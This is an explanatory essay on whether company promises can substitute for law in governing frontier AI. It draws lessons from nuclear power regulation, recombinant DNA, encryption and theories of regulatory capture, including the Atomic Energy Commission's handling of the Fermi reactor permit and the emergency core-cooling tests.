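# What nuclear power, biotechnology and other past technologies show about governing AI by company promises or by law

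## Why compare AI with nuclear power and biotechnology?

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The main American ones are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX), and they compete fiercely. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes the top technology firms as spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and other AI infrastructure. People who run these companies also say publicly that the product is risky. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September 2026 that "the technology has very real risks" and that how to address them was "still under discussion".

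Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, describes states moving ahead with their own rules in the meantime. Lawyers at Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), see support in both parties for compulsory rules on frontier models, but they call the scope and timing of any law uncertain because different parties control Congress and the White House. At the federal level, the United States therefore relies mainly on company promises. The latest is the White House accord, a voluntary text on internal controls and outside audits that the five developers and the chip-maker Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026.

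Voluntary commitments by AI companies have only a short record, but other industries have a longer one. Private companies have built reactors, airliners and chemical plants, and have engineered bacteria, while the public worried about what they were doing. These companies also had a financial reason to move quickly. Governments sometimes responded with statutes, sometimes let the industry regulate itself, and quite often chose something in between. People study these cases to learn whether voluntary commitments can substitute for binding rules, and if so under what conditions.

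### From promise to law

The arrangements differ in who writes the standard, who checks whether companies meet it, and what happens to one that doesn't. A restaurant kitchen can illustrate the range.

A **voluntary commitment** is a public promise that no law requires a company to make and that carries no legal penalty of its own, though in many countries a business that misleads its customers can still break general consumer law. For example, a restaurant might put a card in its window promising to throw away cooked rice after two hours. If the cook keeps the rice until evening, regulars who find out may eat elsewhere. President Trump called the White House accord "morally binding". As Outlook India explained in *Trump Says AI Deal Is ‘Morally Binding’, Urges Tech Giants To ‘Self-Police’*, in practice this means political and reputational pressure without a legal obligation.

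In **self-regulation**, an industry sets standards for its members and checks that they meet them. For example, a town's restaurant owners might form an association, write a hygiene code, send their chefs to inspect one another's kitchens, and remove the association's plaque from any restaurant that fails.

Under **delegated certification**, the law requires the check, but the regulator lets the manufacturer's own staff carry it out on the regulator's behalf. For example, a city might require a yearly inspection of every restaurant kitchen but authorise the head chef, who is paid by the restaurant, to do it and sign the form for the city.

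A **binding rule** is a statute, regulation or licence condition that a public authority can enforce with penalties. For example, a city inspector can visit a restaurant unannounced and fine the owner or close the kitchen.

This order ranks the forms from least law to most law and does not rank them by safety. A strict association may inspect more often than a city with two inspectors. Binding rules can also weaken through regulatory capture, in which an industry influences its regulator to serve the industry's interests. The forms can be combined. For example, an American nuclear plant holds a federal licence and also answers to an inspection body run by the operators.

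### Four tests of a substitute

A promise substitutes for a rule if it protects the public about as well as the rule would have. This is easier to judge as four separate tests: coverage (whether all the relevant firms sign), compliance (whether they do what they signed up to do), verification (whether outsiders can tell if they comply) and durability (whether they keep the promise when it goes against their interests).

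Suppose ten firms hire out boats on a lake. After a near-drowning, they draw up a pledge that every passenger will wear a life jacket and that no boat will go out in a strong wind. Eight of the ten sign. The two that don't sign charge the least and carry 40 per cent of the passengers, so the pledge covers only 60 per cent. Six of the eight signers keep the pledge, and they carry 45 per cent of the passengers, so fewer than half of all passengers get the promised protection.

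People ashore would know this only in part. A visitor on the jetty can see whether passengers wear jackets, but not whether the foam inside has rotted or whether the firm read its wind gauge honestly. The 45 per cent figure is given in the example, but the town would not know it. The promise's durability is tested on the busiest Saturday in August, when there is a queue on the jetty and the wind is rising. The two firms that did not sign keep sailing, so a signer that keeps its boats tied up loses its best day's business of the year to them.

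Failing one test can lead to failing another. The two outsiders are free riders who benefit from the lake's reputation for safety while the other firms pay for it, and the longer this goes on, the less reason the others have to keep paying. The town council could change these incentives without passing a bylaw, by making it known that it will pass one after the first drowning. This background threat of law would give the signers a reason to pressure the two outsiders.

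A fair comparison has to consider how well officials enforce a rule as well as how well companies keep a promise. A bylaw would have the great advantage of covering all ten hire firms from its first day. But if the council employs only one warden, who visits once a week, compliance and verification may be no better than before, and a later council can repeal the bylaw when the firms complain.

### The limits of historical analogy

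Few technologies have been new, dangerous, profitable and in the public eye all at once, and the history of each has happened only once. Nobody can test rules for a whole industry the way researchers test a drug, by giving it to some patients and not to others. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, the operators founded their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and the federal regulator tightened its requirements in the same years. If the plants then became safer, the sequence of events doesn't show how much each change contributed. The chemical industry is a partial exception, because some firms joined its voluntary programme and others didn't, so researchers could compare the two groups. But the firms that joined may have differed from the rest before they did so.

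The choice of past cases is also skewed towards famous ones. In *We've Been Here Before*, the historians Aidinoff and Kaiser complain that commentators on new technology rely too heavily on a single episode, usually the Manhattan Project or the 1975 Asilomar meeting. The Manhattan Project was the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. At Asilomar, in California, biologists agreed on safeguards for recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. The meeting is widely seen as proof that experts can restrain themselves.

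Aidinoff and Kaiser also describe an earlier attempt at voluntary restraint, which went worse. In the spring of 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard urged his colleagues to stop publishing on nuclear fission because he feared it could lead to a weapon. Some refused. He then proposed that physicists submit their papers as usual, to establish who had been first, while journal editors held back the dangerous ones. This plan too was voluntary and unenforceable, and it proved hard to carry out. It also backfired. The Soviet physicist Igor Kurchatov and his colleagues noticed that the *Physical Review* was publishing fewer papers on fission, took this as confirmation of their suspicions and pressed Soviet officials harder. Someone who knows only about Asilomar will think better of voluntary restraint than someone who knows both stories.

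Aidinoff and Kaiser conclude that self-policing by technical experts is "never enough" to earn public trust. Their three episodes (nuclear weapons, biomedicine and forensic science) don't support a claim as strong as "never". Their advice on method is easier to defend. They recommend using several analogies at once and studying where each one fails as closely as where it fits.

The physical technology is the most obvious place where the comparison might fail. A reactor stays in one place and burns fuel that inspectors can weigh, while a trained AI model is a file that anyone with a copy can duplicate. This difference matters most for verification, and scholarly comparisons often return to it.

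### What scholars have drawn from the comparison

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), published by the American policy research organisation RAND, compares AI with nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption products and genetic engineering. Vermeer chose these four mainly because influential people were already proposing to borrow from the way governments and scientists had handled them, and also because they differ from one another. This selection, too, was therefore partly based on fame, as Vermeer acknowledges. The paper compares the technologies on four characteristics: whether they pose security or safety risks, whether they are dual-use (useful to both the military and civilians), whether entry is expensive, and whether there are physical assets that somebody can control.

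Nuclear technology has all four. Encryption has the risks and the military use, but it is cheap to enter and offers little to get hold of. Genetic engineering, as it stood around the time of Asilomar, was risky and involved controllable physical material, with low barriers to entry and no dual use. The Internet began with no overt danger to life. Vermeer's advice follows from this grid, and it is conditional:

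- If AI turns out to be very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on hardware that governments can monitor, nuclear arrangements are worth copying in part.
- If it poses minimal risks, governments can leave most of the work to private standard-setting bodies, as they did with the Internet.
- If it is dangerous and also cheap to build, the closest model is genetic engineering, where researchers and trusted institutions worked out shared norms.

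He calls none of the four a perfect analogue.

Two of his findings bear on promises and rules. The first is that the pause in recombinant DNA research held because a small community of researchers agreed on the risks. There was no such agreement when a 2023 open letter called for a pause in AI development, and even many of its signatories ignored the call. The second is that binding rules are hard to enforce on software. For about two decades, United States law restricted exports of strong encryption. Determined users got it anyway, American software firms probably lost sales, and the government lost trust that it has not regained.

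Vermeer's nuclear chapter is less useful on this question than its prominence suggests, because it is mostly about non-proliferation, the effort by governments to stop other governments from getting nuclear weapons. Private companies had little part in that effort. In the United States, they became involved in nuclear power after 1954, when Congress amended the Atomic Energy Act to encourage them. Aidinoff and Kaiser call the results mixed. An AI developer has much more in common with a utility that owns a reactor, sells electricity and holds a federal licence than with a nuclear-armed state.

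The wider literature has the same imbalance. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. She sorted them into four groups: the early years of a transformative technology, international security strategy, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. Only the domestic group deals mainly with a regulator facing a company, and Hatz describes it as relatively new. Researchers in this group draw on bodies such as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Aviation Administration. They tend to favor a single outside overseer with technical expertise, compulsory learning from accidents and near misses, and what one of the works calls "affirmative safety", which requires the developer to show that a risk stays below a set threshold instead of requiring the regulator to prove danger. Hatz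 finds these researchers quite optimistic that proven frameworks will carry over to AI.

Studies comparing AI with earlier technologies sometimes disagree, even about the same events. One study of the physicist Leo Szilard's efforts to keep nuclear research secret finds that they had limited or ambiguous success, while another holds that secrecy can damage deliberation and the trust that cooperation needs. Many people have proposed an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Most analyses of the idea also stress its limits, because software is much harder to monitor than uranium. But one author argues that checking compliance with AI agreements could become about as manageable as nuclear arms control if inspectors concentrate on the specialised chips that training requires. However, chips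 are harder to detect than radioactive material, and once someone has released a trained model, it is too late to stop it spreading by controlling chips.

Critics say AI differs too much from nuclear technology for the analogy to hold: it is general-purpose and digital, and private firms lead its development. Hatz replies that much of the analogy's use does not depend on close resemblance. It provides concepts and warnings from past failures, and it widens the range of policies people are willing to discuss. Her reply is persuasive for concepts and policy ideas, but less so for warnings. A past failure is a warning only if its cause is also present in the new case, so the two cases must be similar in at least that respect. Her sample cannot settle the dispute either, because she included works that use nuclear history to support recommendations for AI. Those works show how researchers use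 the comparison, but not how often it misleads them.

Critics of the comparison can also overstate how clear the line is between peaceful and dangerous uses of nuclear technology. They often object that AI has no such line. Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, argues in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that most proliferation crises were disputes about where the line lay, and that negotiators drew it over many years. The resulting controls were the ones states would accept, which were not always the most fool-proof.

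The useful things to learn from a past case about promises and rules are who had a reason to keep a promise, who could see it broken, and what changed when keeping it began to cost money. The cases below all involve private companies under commercial pressure, but they differ in who checked on the companies.

| Technology | Commercial pressure | Form of oversight |
|---|---|---|
| US nuclear power up to the 1970s | Manufacturers and utilities building a new market | Federal licences, for many years from an agency that also had to promote the industry |
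| US nuclear power after 1979 | One operator's accident could turn the public against all of them | Federal licences plus self-regulation through INPO |
| Recombinant DNA | Start-ups hoping to sell medicines | A voluntary moratorium, then federal guidelines for federally funded laboratories |
| Later biotechnology | Sellers competing on price and speed | Some safeguards left voluntary |
| Airliners | Rival manufacturers hurrying new models to market | Binding rules with delegated certification |
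| Chemicals | The cost of safer plants, and a bad name that all firms share | An industry programme alongside environmental law |
| Frontier AI | Rival developers and very large investments | Mainly promises at US federal level, with laws in some states and the European Union |

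## What is regulatory capture, and how can it be recognised?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry repeatedly or consistently turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. This complicates any comparison between promises and laws, because a law enforced by a captured agency may protect the public no better than a voluntary commitment would, and people may trust it more than they should. But critics allege capture much more often than they prove it.

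Suspicion of regulatory capture is at least as old as federal regulation in the United States. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon afterwards became attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision while supervising very little, and that as it aged it would lean further towards "the business and railroad view of things". In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) point out that scholars have quoted this letter ever since as evidence of capture. They explain that it is only a prediction by someone who may have had an interest in the outcome, so it doesn't show what the commission went on to do.

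### From ageing agencies to industries that want rules

The political scientist Marver Bernstein developed a general theory of this kind of decline in his 1955 book *Regulating Business by Independent Commission*, in which commissions pass through gestation, youth, maturity and old age. Public anger at some abuse leads the legislature to create a commission, which starts out eager but inexperienced. The public and politicians then turn to other matters, while the commission deals every day with the firms it regulates. It comes to value good relations with them and ends up protecting their position. On this account, public neglect can lead to capture without anyone planning it.

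Bernstein wrote in *The Regulatory Process* (1961) that the claim that industries capture their regulators had gained credence "partly by repetition", and that scholars had rarely published in-depth studies of particular agencies.

Weingast (1978) attributed the decline to voters losing interest rather than to the agency's age. While a regulatory issue affects how some people vote, politicians gain by making the agency serve those voters. Once it no longer does, producers dominate the agency's policy. On this account, a captured agency can recover if the public starts to care again, for example after an accident.

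George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries often want regulation from the start. This differs from the usual account, such as Bernstein's, in which an industry wears down a regulator created to restrain it. As a rule, Stigler wrote, regulation is "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He allowed for exceptions, such as heavy taxes on whiskey.

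Only the state can legally force people to do things, and Stigler argued that an industry can use that power to get subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products or fix prices. He expected industries to prefer barriers to new competitors over cash subsidies, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who share it. His example was the American quota on imported oil, which cost consumers $5 billion or more a year in higher prices. The industry would have been equally happy with $2.5 billion in cash, but refiners would have had to share it with every new refinery. He also noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed any new major carrier to start since its creation in 1938.

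Stigler's most detailed test concerned lorries. By the early 1930s every American state limited their size and weight, and railways were losing short-distance freight to them. He compared the states and found stricter limits where rail journeys were short, because lorries competed most with trains there. Limits were looser where farmers owned many lorries and where the roads were good. For four-wheel lorries, these three factors accounted for about half of the variation in limits between states.

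This is only partly evidence of capture, because a state with poor roads has a good public reason to keep heavy lorries off them. The rules in Texas and Louisiana are harder to explain that way. Both states limited loads to 7,000 pounds for lorries serving two or more railway stations, and to 14,000 pounds for those serving only one. The number of stations on a lorry's route doesn't affect how much it damages the road, but it does affect whether the lorry competes with a train.

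### Why a few firms can beat millions of citizens

Even in a democracy, a small industry can win rules that cost everyone else money. Suppose a licensing rule keeps new competitors out of a market with ten firms. Each firm earns an extra $20 million a year, or $200 million in total. Prices rise, and 100 million customers each pay $3 more, or $300 million in total. Customers lose $100 million more than the firms gain, and they would easily defeat the rule in a well-informed vote.

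But the firms have a much stronger reason to act than the customers. If a lobbying campaign costs $5 million a year, a firm that pays for all of it still comes out $15 million ahead, and ten firms can easily meet to split the bill. A customer who spends an hour reading about the rule has probably used more than $3 worth of time. If every customer gave 50 cents, they would raise $50 million, ten times the firms' budget. However, somebody would have to find and persuade them all, and each customer would benefit just as much if only the others paid.

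A legislator faces the same imbalance. The ten firms will remember her vote and may fund her opponent, while most customers will never know how she voted and will choose between candidates on many other issues. The same was true of the oil quota, which cost the roughly 200 million Americans of the time about $25 each a year.

This argument explains why industries have an advantage, but it doesn't show that they always win. Later economists added competing interest groups to Stigler's model, and broad public interests do sometimes prevail. Safety rules also differ from price rules because an accident leaves identifiable victims and makes the public pay attention, at least for a while. Before an accident, each of many people bears a small risk that is easy to ignore.

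### Four channels of influence

Stigler's argument explains why firms try to influence regulation, but it explains less about how officials inside an agency come to make decisions that favour those firms. This happens through four main channels, and a reform that closes one may leave the others open.

The most visible sign of regulatory capture is the movement of people between agencies and industry, often called the revolving door. An official who hopes for a job at a company has a reason not to anger it. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, a study of American financial regulation before the crisis that began in 2007, the legal scholar James Kwak (2014) cites a count of 148 former employees of financial regulators who registered as lobbyists between 2009 and mid-2010. The count shows how common the move was, but not whether any of them had done the industry favours before leaving.

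Companies can also capture a regulator through the information they give it. They usually know more about their products than the regulator does, and an agency may not have the staff to check what they tell it. American agencies must consider every submission they receive, so a company can swamp them with complicated material. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls this "information capture". It can affect an agency whose officials are honest and want to serve the public.

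The third channel is a shared outlook, which Kwak calls **cultural capture**. He argues that regulators are more likely to accept a view from people they see as part of their own group, people of higher status, or people they know socially. He bases this partly on experiments. For example, trainee officers in the Swiss military trusted members of their own platoon more than members of others, even though the army had assigned them to platoons at random.

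Kwak also describes a visit to a large bank in 2010 by staff who were setting up a new consumer protection agency. A bank executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. "No, I'm one of you," the person replied, and explained that he worked for the bank's existing regulator. This is only one anecdote, and Kwak accepts that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that a shared outlook decided a policy, because people can always have several reasons for believing something.

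The fourth channel is money in politics. Stigler wrote that an industry wins political parties' support with votes and resources, including campaign contributions and fund-raising work. Legislators can then put pressure on the agency through the committees that oversee it. They can also write the industry's wishes into law, so that even an agency that applies the law faithfully will serve the industry. Companies can also threaten a political or legal fight, which may make an official who wants to act in the public interest back down.

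### A stricter definition

Carpenter and Moss think that researchers and journalists have been too quick to find capture. Their definition requires both intent and action by the industry, so it isn't enough that the industry benefits. Someone who alleges capture should:

- give an account of what the public interest required, specific enough that evidence or argument could show it to be wrong;
- show that policy moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's interest;
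- show that the industry deliberately pushed for the change, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Suppose the town council passes a bylaw on life jackets for the boat-hire firms on the lake, and its warden checks the foam in every jacket each spring. Three years later, the warden starts checking only every fifth spring. Tests showing that the foam rots within two years would establish that the public interest required more frequent checks and that the new policy had moved away from it. The third step needs evidence of what the firms did, such as letters asking the council for the change. If the council had cut the warden's hours to save money and the firms had never asked for it, they would have benefited from the change without having captured the regulator.

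In this example the firms want less regulation, whereas Stigler was mainly worried about industries that wanted more. Carpenter and Moss call the weakening of rules or enforcement **corrosive capture**, and think most recent complaints about capture are of this kind. Corrosive capture can even work through new federal rules. In 2003 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks, proposed rules that would let those banks ignore more state laws. Kwak reports that the agency received more than 2,700 comment letters, and that the vast majority of those written individually opposed the proposals. The agency made some changes but kept the central policy.

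Carpenter and Moss also classify capture by how much damage it does. Under **weak capture**, industry influence makes regulation less useful, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under **strong capture**, the public would be better off with no regulation at all, or with a completely new system. Suppose the lake bylaw, properly enforced, is worth $100,000 a year to the town after all its costs. If pressure from the firms reduces this to $40,000, the capture is weak. If the firms also persuade the council to refuse licences to new competitors, and the resulting higher prices bring the value down to minus $20,000, the capture is strong.

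The distinction between weak and strong capture depends on how regulation affects the public, not on officials' motives. An official could care only about the industry and still enforce rules that do more good than harm. In the conclusion to their book, Moss and Carpenter write that most regulatory systems, and perhaps all, are weakly captured, and that they suspect strong capture is much rarer. They base this judgement on case studies, mostly of American agencies, rather than on a measured rate.

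If they are right, evidence of capture does not usually justify replacing a law with a promise. A weakly captured law may still protect people better than a promise would. Where the capture is corrosive, repealing the law could give the industry the rest of what it wanted.

### Two hard cases

An agency may side with an industry because the industry is right. In 1992 Barbara Smiley, a Californian, sued Citibank, claiming that its credit card late fees broke California law. During the case, the Comptroller's office proposed a regulation that classed late fees as interest, which meant that only the law of South Dakota, where Citibank had put its credit card business, applied to them. The Supreme Court deferred to the agency and ruled for the bank.

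The timing looks suspicious, and 25 states had supported Smiley. But Kwak notes a reasonable argument on the other side, that credit might become cheaper if banks didn't have to follow fifty different sets of rules on fees. The agency might also have reached its view simply by interpreting the statute. The case therefore doesn't clearly meet the first or third part of the standard.

Capture is easier to judge when an agency fails to enforce its own rules. Another banking regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision, let the bank IndyMac backdate new capital so that it looked stronger than it was and avoided extra restrictions. It is hard to see how this served the public. Most disputes are less clear, and an agency that shares the industry's outlook will sincerely believe the industry is right. It therefore helps to ask whether the agency had any independent way to check if the industry was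 wrong.

The other hard case is a company that asks for regulation. ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) cites a March 2019 article in which Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, called for new rules for the internet. Stigler's theory suggests looking at who the rules would keep out of the market. Suppose a safety rule costs every company $10 million a year. That is 0.2 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in $5 billion, but half for one that takes in $20 million.

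A rule can protect the public and still have this effect. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. Small drug companies find it much harder than large ones to afford the tests needed to prove that a medicine works, and the costs of the 2010 American bank reforms led many smaller banks to leave the market.

A company may also have an honest reason to ask for a rule. The firms on the lake that kept their pledge were losing business to firms that never signed it, and a bylaw would have held them all to the same standard. Asking for regulation is therefore not evidence of capture by itself. The details of the request are more informative. Suspicion becomes much stronger if the company lobbies against a cheaper version of the rule that would protect the public equally well.

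### Can outcomes alone prove capture?

Stigler thought that a regulation's "truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects", meaning who gained and who lost. Many later studies followed this advice. For example, the economists Ann Bartel and Lacy Glenn Thomas reported that workplace safety and environmental rules fell more heavily on small firms and on industries in the American South. They concluded that other firms were using regulation to harm their rivals.

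The main objection is that this method will nearly always find capture. The economist Roger Noll pointed out that every regulation moves money from some people to others, so anyone who looks for winners will find them. Bad results don't prove capture either. Writing about the financial crisis, Kwak points out that a policy can be a reasonable bet and still turn out badly, though he doubts the crisis was just bad luck.

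Defenders of a looser standard can reply that a strict one will miss real cases, because companies rarely leave a record of improper influence. Carpenter and Moss accept that theirs may do so, but they believe that false accusations are currently the more common mistake. New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of their book, calls their definition "exceptionally demanding" and notes that perhaps no case meets it without controversy. Carpenter and Moss write that the Civil Aeronautics Board comes closest among American cases, but that even there, proof that the airlines' deliberate efforts caused the policy remains elusive.

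The strict standard makes most sense for deciding whether to accuse a particular agency of capture. Governments can take precautions on weaker evidence. For example, a legislature can pay for independent experts or limit how soon officials may work for the companies they regulated. Kwak warns that if governments guard only against officials' material self-interest, they will protect regulation from bribery but not from the other ways companies influence it.

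## How did nuclear regulators come to serve the industry they policed?

Until 1974, a single US agency was responsible for both promoting nuclear power and regulating its safety. In Japan, the safety regulator was part of the ministry that promoted the industry until 2012. Under these **dual mandates**, officials in both countries delayed safety measures that would have slowed the industry. The delays don't prove that the industry had captured its regulators, because a government that wants nuclear power may favour the industry without pressure from it.

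### An agency told to build an industry

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to run what was almost a government monopoly on nuclear technology. Private companies could not use the technology commercially until Congress passed a new Atomic Energy Act in 1954. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) attributes the change mainly to the Cold War, when American officials feared that the Soviet Union would be first to offer nuclear electricity to countries short of power. Walker and Wellock wrote their history for the agency that succeeded the AEC, but they often criticize the AEC.

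The 1954 Act required the AEC to keep making weapons, encourage commercial nuclear power, and protect the public from its hazards. Few companies were eager to invest, so the AEC offered research in its national laboratories and seven years' free use of government-owned fuel to those that would pay to build plants. Democrats on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC for Congress, complained that progress was too slow. In 1956 they nearly passed a bill that would have made the AEC build six plants itself. The AEC's leaders believed in private enterprise, so they badly needed private reactors to show as progress.

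This affected how the commissioners thought about safety. They knew that one bad accident could destroy the industry, but they also worried about scaring off investors. One of them, Willard Libby, said in 1955 that the great danger was that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

It was hard to tell which regulations were unnecessary. Engineers had little experience of how well metals would last inside a reactor, for example. The AEC therefore judged each application separately, in two steps. A company could get a construction permit if there was "reasonable assurance" that the plant would be safe, and it needed a separate licence to operate the finished plant. This gave the AEC time to investigate open questions during construction. But by the time the AEC had answers, the company would have spent millions of dollars on the plant, making it much harder for the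 AEC to refuse the operating licence.

### The Fermi permit

In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build the Fermi reactor on Lake Erie, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. It was to be a fast breeder, which makes more fuel than it uses, and engineers knew much less about breeders than about ordinary reactors. The AEC's outside safety advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reported privately that there was not enough information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. They also doubted that the company could settle the matter on its schedule.

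That June the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, defended the agency's budget before Congress. To show that industry was making progress, he mentioned that he would attend the reactor's ground-breaking on 8 August, although the AEC had not yet decided whether to allow the reactor. The next day another commissioner, Thomas Murray, disclosed the advisers' doubts. The AEC would show their report to the Joint Committee only in confidence, and it refused to give the governor of Michigan a copy.

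On 2 August the commissioners approved the permit by three votes to one, with Murray against. They labelled it "conditional" because the company still had to resolve the safety questions before it could operate the plant. The AEC's staff supported the decision, since the company had agreed to run tests. Commissioner Harold Vance admitted that the AEC would not ordinarily issue a permit until it was satisfied about safety, but he argued that waiting might delay "a very important program".

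Ten years later, in October 1966, a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant in the Fermi reactor, and some of its fuel melted. Nobody outside the plant was hurt. The advisers had been right that too little was known about this kind of reactor, though the accident doesn't prove that the permit was a mistake.

Vance's admission is good evidence, by Carpenter and Moss's standard, that policy moved away from the public interest, because the AEC was relaxing its usual test. There is much less evidence that the industry deliberately caused the shift. The company asked for a permit and promised to run tests, as any applicant might. Walker and Wellock trace the decision to the AEC's own wish for an advanced reactor that would show its programme was working.

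### Who pays for an accident?

In March 1957 the AEC published WASH-740, a Brookhaven National Laboratory study of what a major reactor accident could do. In the worst case it considered, an accident near a large city would kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion of property damage. WASH-740 described such an accident as extremely unlikely.

Private insurers would cover each reactor for up to $60 million, far more than they offered any other American industry but less than 1 per cent of $7 billion. Companies asked the government to cover more. The chairman of Consolidated Edison said his company would not load fuel into its Indian Point plant, near New York City, until the problem was solved. A General Electric executive told Congress in 1957 that without a law his company would stop work on a plant it was already building.

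Congress responded in August 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which added $500 million of government cover for each accident and limited total liability to the resulting $560 million. The AEC had at first opposed naming a figure, because nobody had a reliable way to estimate the damage. Senator Clinton Anderson, one of the Act's two sponsors, didn't want to give the industry unlimited government cover, so he chose $500 million rather arbitrarily. Congress could vote more money after an accident, but it didn't have to.

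A cap on liability weakens an operator's financial reason to spend on safety. Suppose a reactor has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that does $7 billion of damage to its neighbours. A safety system that costs $200,000 a year would halve that chance, preventing an average of $350,000 of damage a year, so it is worth buying for the public. But the operator and its insurer are liable for only the first $60 million. The system would save them an average of $3,000 a year, so the operator has almost no reason to buy it if it considers only claims for damages.

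Removing the cap would have a limited effect, because a company worth $500 million cannot pay out more than that before it goes bankrupt. Even with unlimited liability, the system would save it only $25,000 a year on average. An operator also has a strong reason to prevent serious accidents because it would lose its own reactor. It has less reason to pay for measures that mainly protect the neighbours, such as a stronger containment building or a site further from a city. The public depends on the regulator to require those measures, so the cap made the AEC's licensing decisions more important.

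The industry clearly acted deliberately here, since executives openly threatened to stop building. It is harder to show that Congress moved away from the public interest. The Act guaranteed victims a fund to claim from, which a bankrupt utility could not have done. Anderson also used it to push through three reforms that the AEC disliked: a permanent legal role for the safety advisers, publication of their reports on licence applications, and a public hearing on every reactor application. The AEC accepted them because it wanted the insurance.

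### The core-cooling hearings

Nuclear power became a large business in the mid-1960s. General Electric offered to build a complete plant in New Jersey for a fixed $66 million, expecting to lose money but hoping to create a market, and Westinghouse made similar offers. The two companies lost hundreds of millions of dollars on these deals. Utilities ordered 4 reactors in 1965 and 31 in 1967. Between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's licensing and inspection workload grew by about 600 per cent, while its regulatory staff grew by about 50 per cent.

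The new reactors were also much bigger than any in operation, which created a safety problem. Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down, so it can melt if the cooling water escapes. Experts were confident that the containment building of a small reactor would hold the radioactive material even if the fuel melted, but in a large reactor the melted fuel might break through. Public safety would therefore depend on the emergency core cooling system, which pumps in new water when the normal supply is lost.

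The safety advisers warned that containment could fail if the emergency cooling did, and a task force confirmed this in 1967. Almost nobody had tested emergency cooling. The AEC had planned a reactor to test it but diverted money from that project to its breeder programme, despite complaints from the advisers and its own regulatory staff.

In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran small preliminary experiments. They heated a model core electrically, let the cooling water escape through a break and then injected emergency water. Steam pressure kept about 90 per cent of the emergency water from reaching the core, and it flowed out through the same break. The model core was 9 inches long, while a real one was 144 inches, and the water channels were different too. The tests cast doubt on the calculations that engineers had used to show that emergency cooling would work, though they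 did not prove that it would fail in a real plant.

The AEC tried to keep the results from the public and even from the Joint Committee. Utilities and the committee were pressing it to license plants faster, and the AEC's chairman was asking President Nixon to support the breeder programme. In June 1971, the AEC issued interim rules before a special staff review had finished. The rules forced some plants to run at lower power. News of the tests came out anyway. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an activist group founded in 1969, criticised the interim rules as vague, and scientists at the AEC's own laboratories shared some of its doubts.

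The AEC held public hearings, which began in early 1972 and took 135 days over a year and a half. The transcripts ran to more than 22,000 pages. The AEC's own experts disagreed with one another about whether the interim rules were good enough, and their testimony often made the front pages. The final rule made only small changes to the interim rules, though Walker and Wellock consider the changes important. The hearings did more to show outsiders the disagreement than to change the rules, and the AEC could no longer present its experts as agreed.

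### Was the Atomic Energy Commission captured?

The core-cooling episode fits the standard better than the Fermi permit does. Public safety required a full investigation of the test results, but the AEC hid them and hurried out a rule. Utilities were pressing for faster licences at the time, but so was Congress, and the breeder programme gave the AEC its own reason for secrecy. The evidence doesn't show how much the companies influenced the decision.

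Other AEC decisions do not look like those of an agency that served the industry. In June 1971 the AEC proposed cutting the radioactive releases permitted from nuclear plants by a factor of about 100, over the industry's protests. One utility executive compared the agency's licensing process to the Spanish Inquisition.

The AEC's record on waste heat is more mixed. Nuclear plants return warm water to rivers and lakes, which can kill fish. The AEC said it had no legal power to regulate this, and the courts agreed. But it also opposed bills to give it that power unless coal and oil plants had to meet the same conditions, because it did not want to put nuclear power at a disadvantage. Utilities at first refused to pay for cooling towers, but by 1971 most new plants on inland waterways included cooling equipment. Congress also extended the AEC's powers, but the utilities gave in largely because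 of pressure from outside the agency, as lawsuits, delays and bad publicity began to cost them more than the towers would.

The dual mandate also makes it hard to say what the public interest required. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that one way to define it is by what Congress wrote into law. The 1954 Act called for both safety and growth, so a commissioner who accepted some risk to get a reactor built could truthfully say he was doing part of his job. Congress had in effect settled much of the conflict between the two goals in advance, by giving the decision to people it would also judge on how many reactors got built.

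Walker and Wellock defend the early regulators on similar grounds. The AEC used the best science it had and never promised that accidents were impossible. They write that it considered growth more urgent than safety, but not more important. If it had waited for every answer before allowing construction, there might have been few reactors to learn from. This is a reasonable defence of issuing a conditional permit. But uncertainty was also a reason to let more people examine the evidence, so the argument does not justify refusing to show the governor of Michigan the safety advisers' report or hiding the cooling tests from Congress.

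The AEC generally favoured the industry's growth when it conflicted with settling safety questions. This does not fully establish that companies caused the bias, because the agency had been told to pursue the same growth they wanted.

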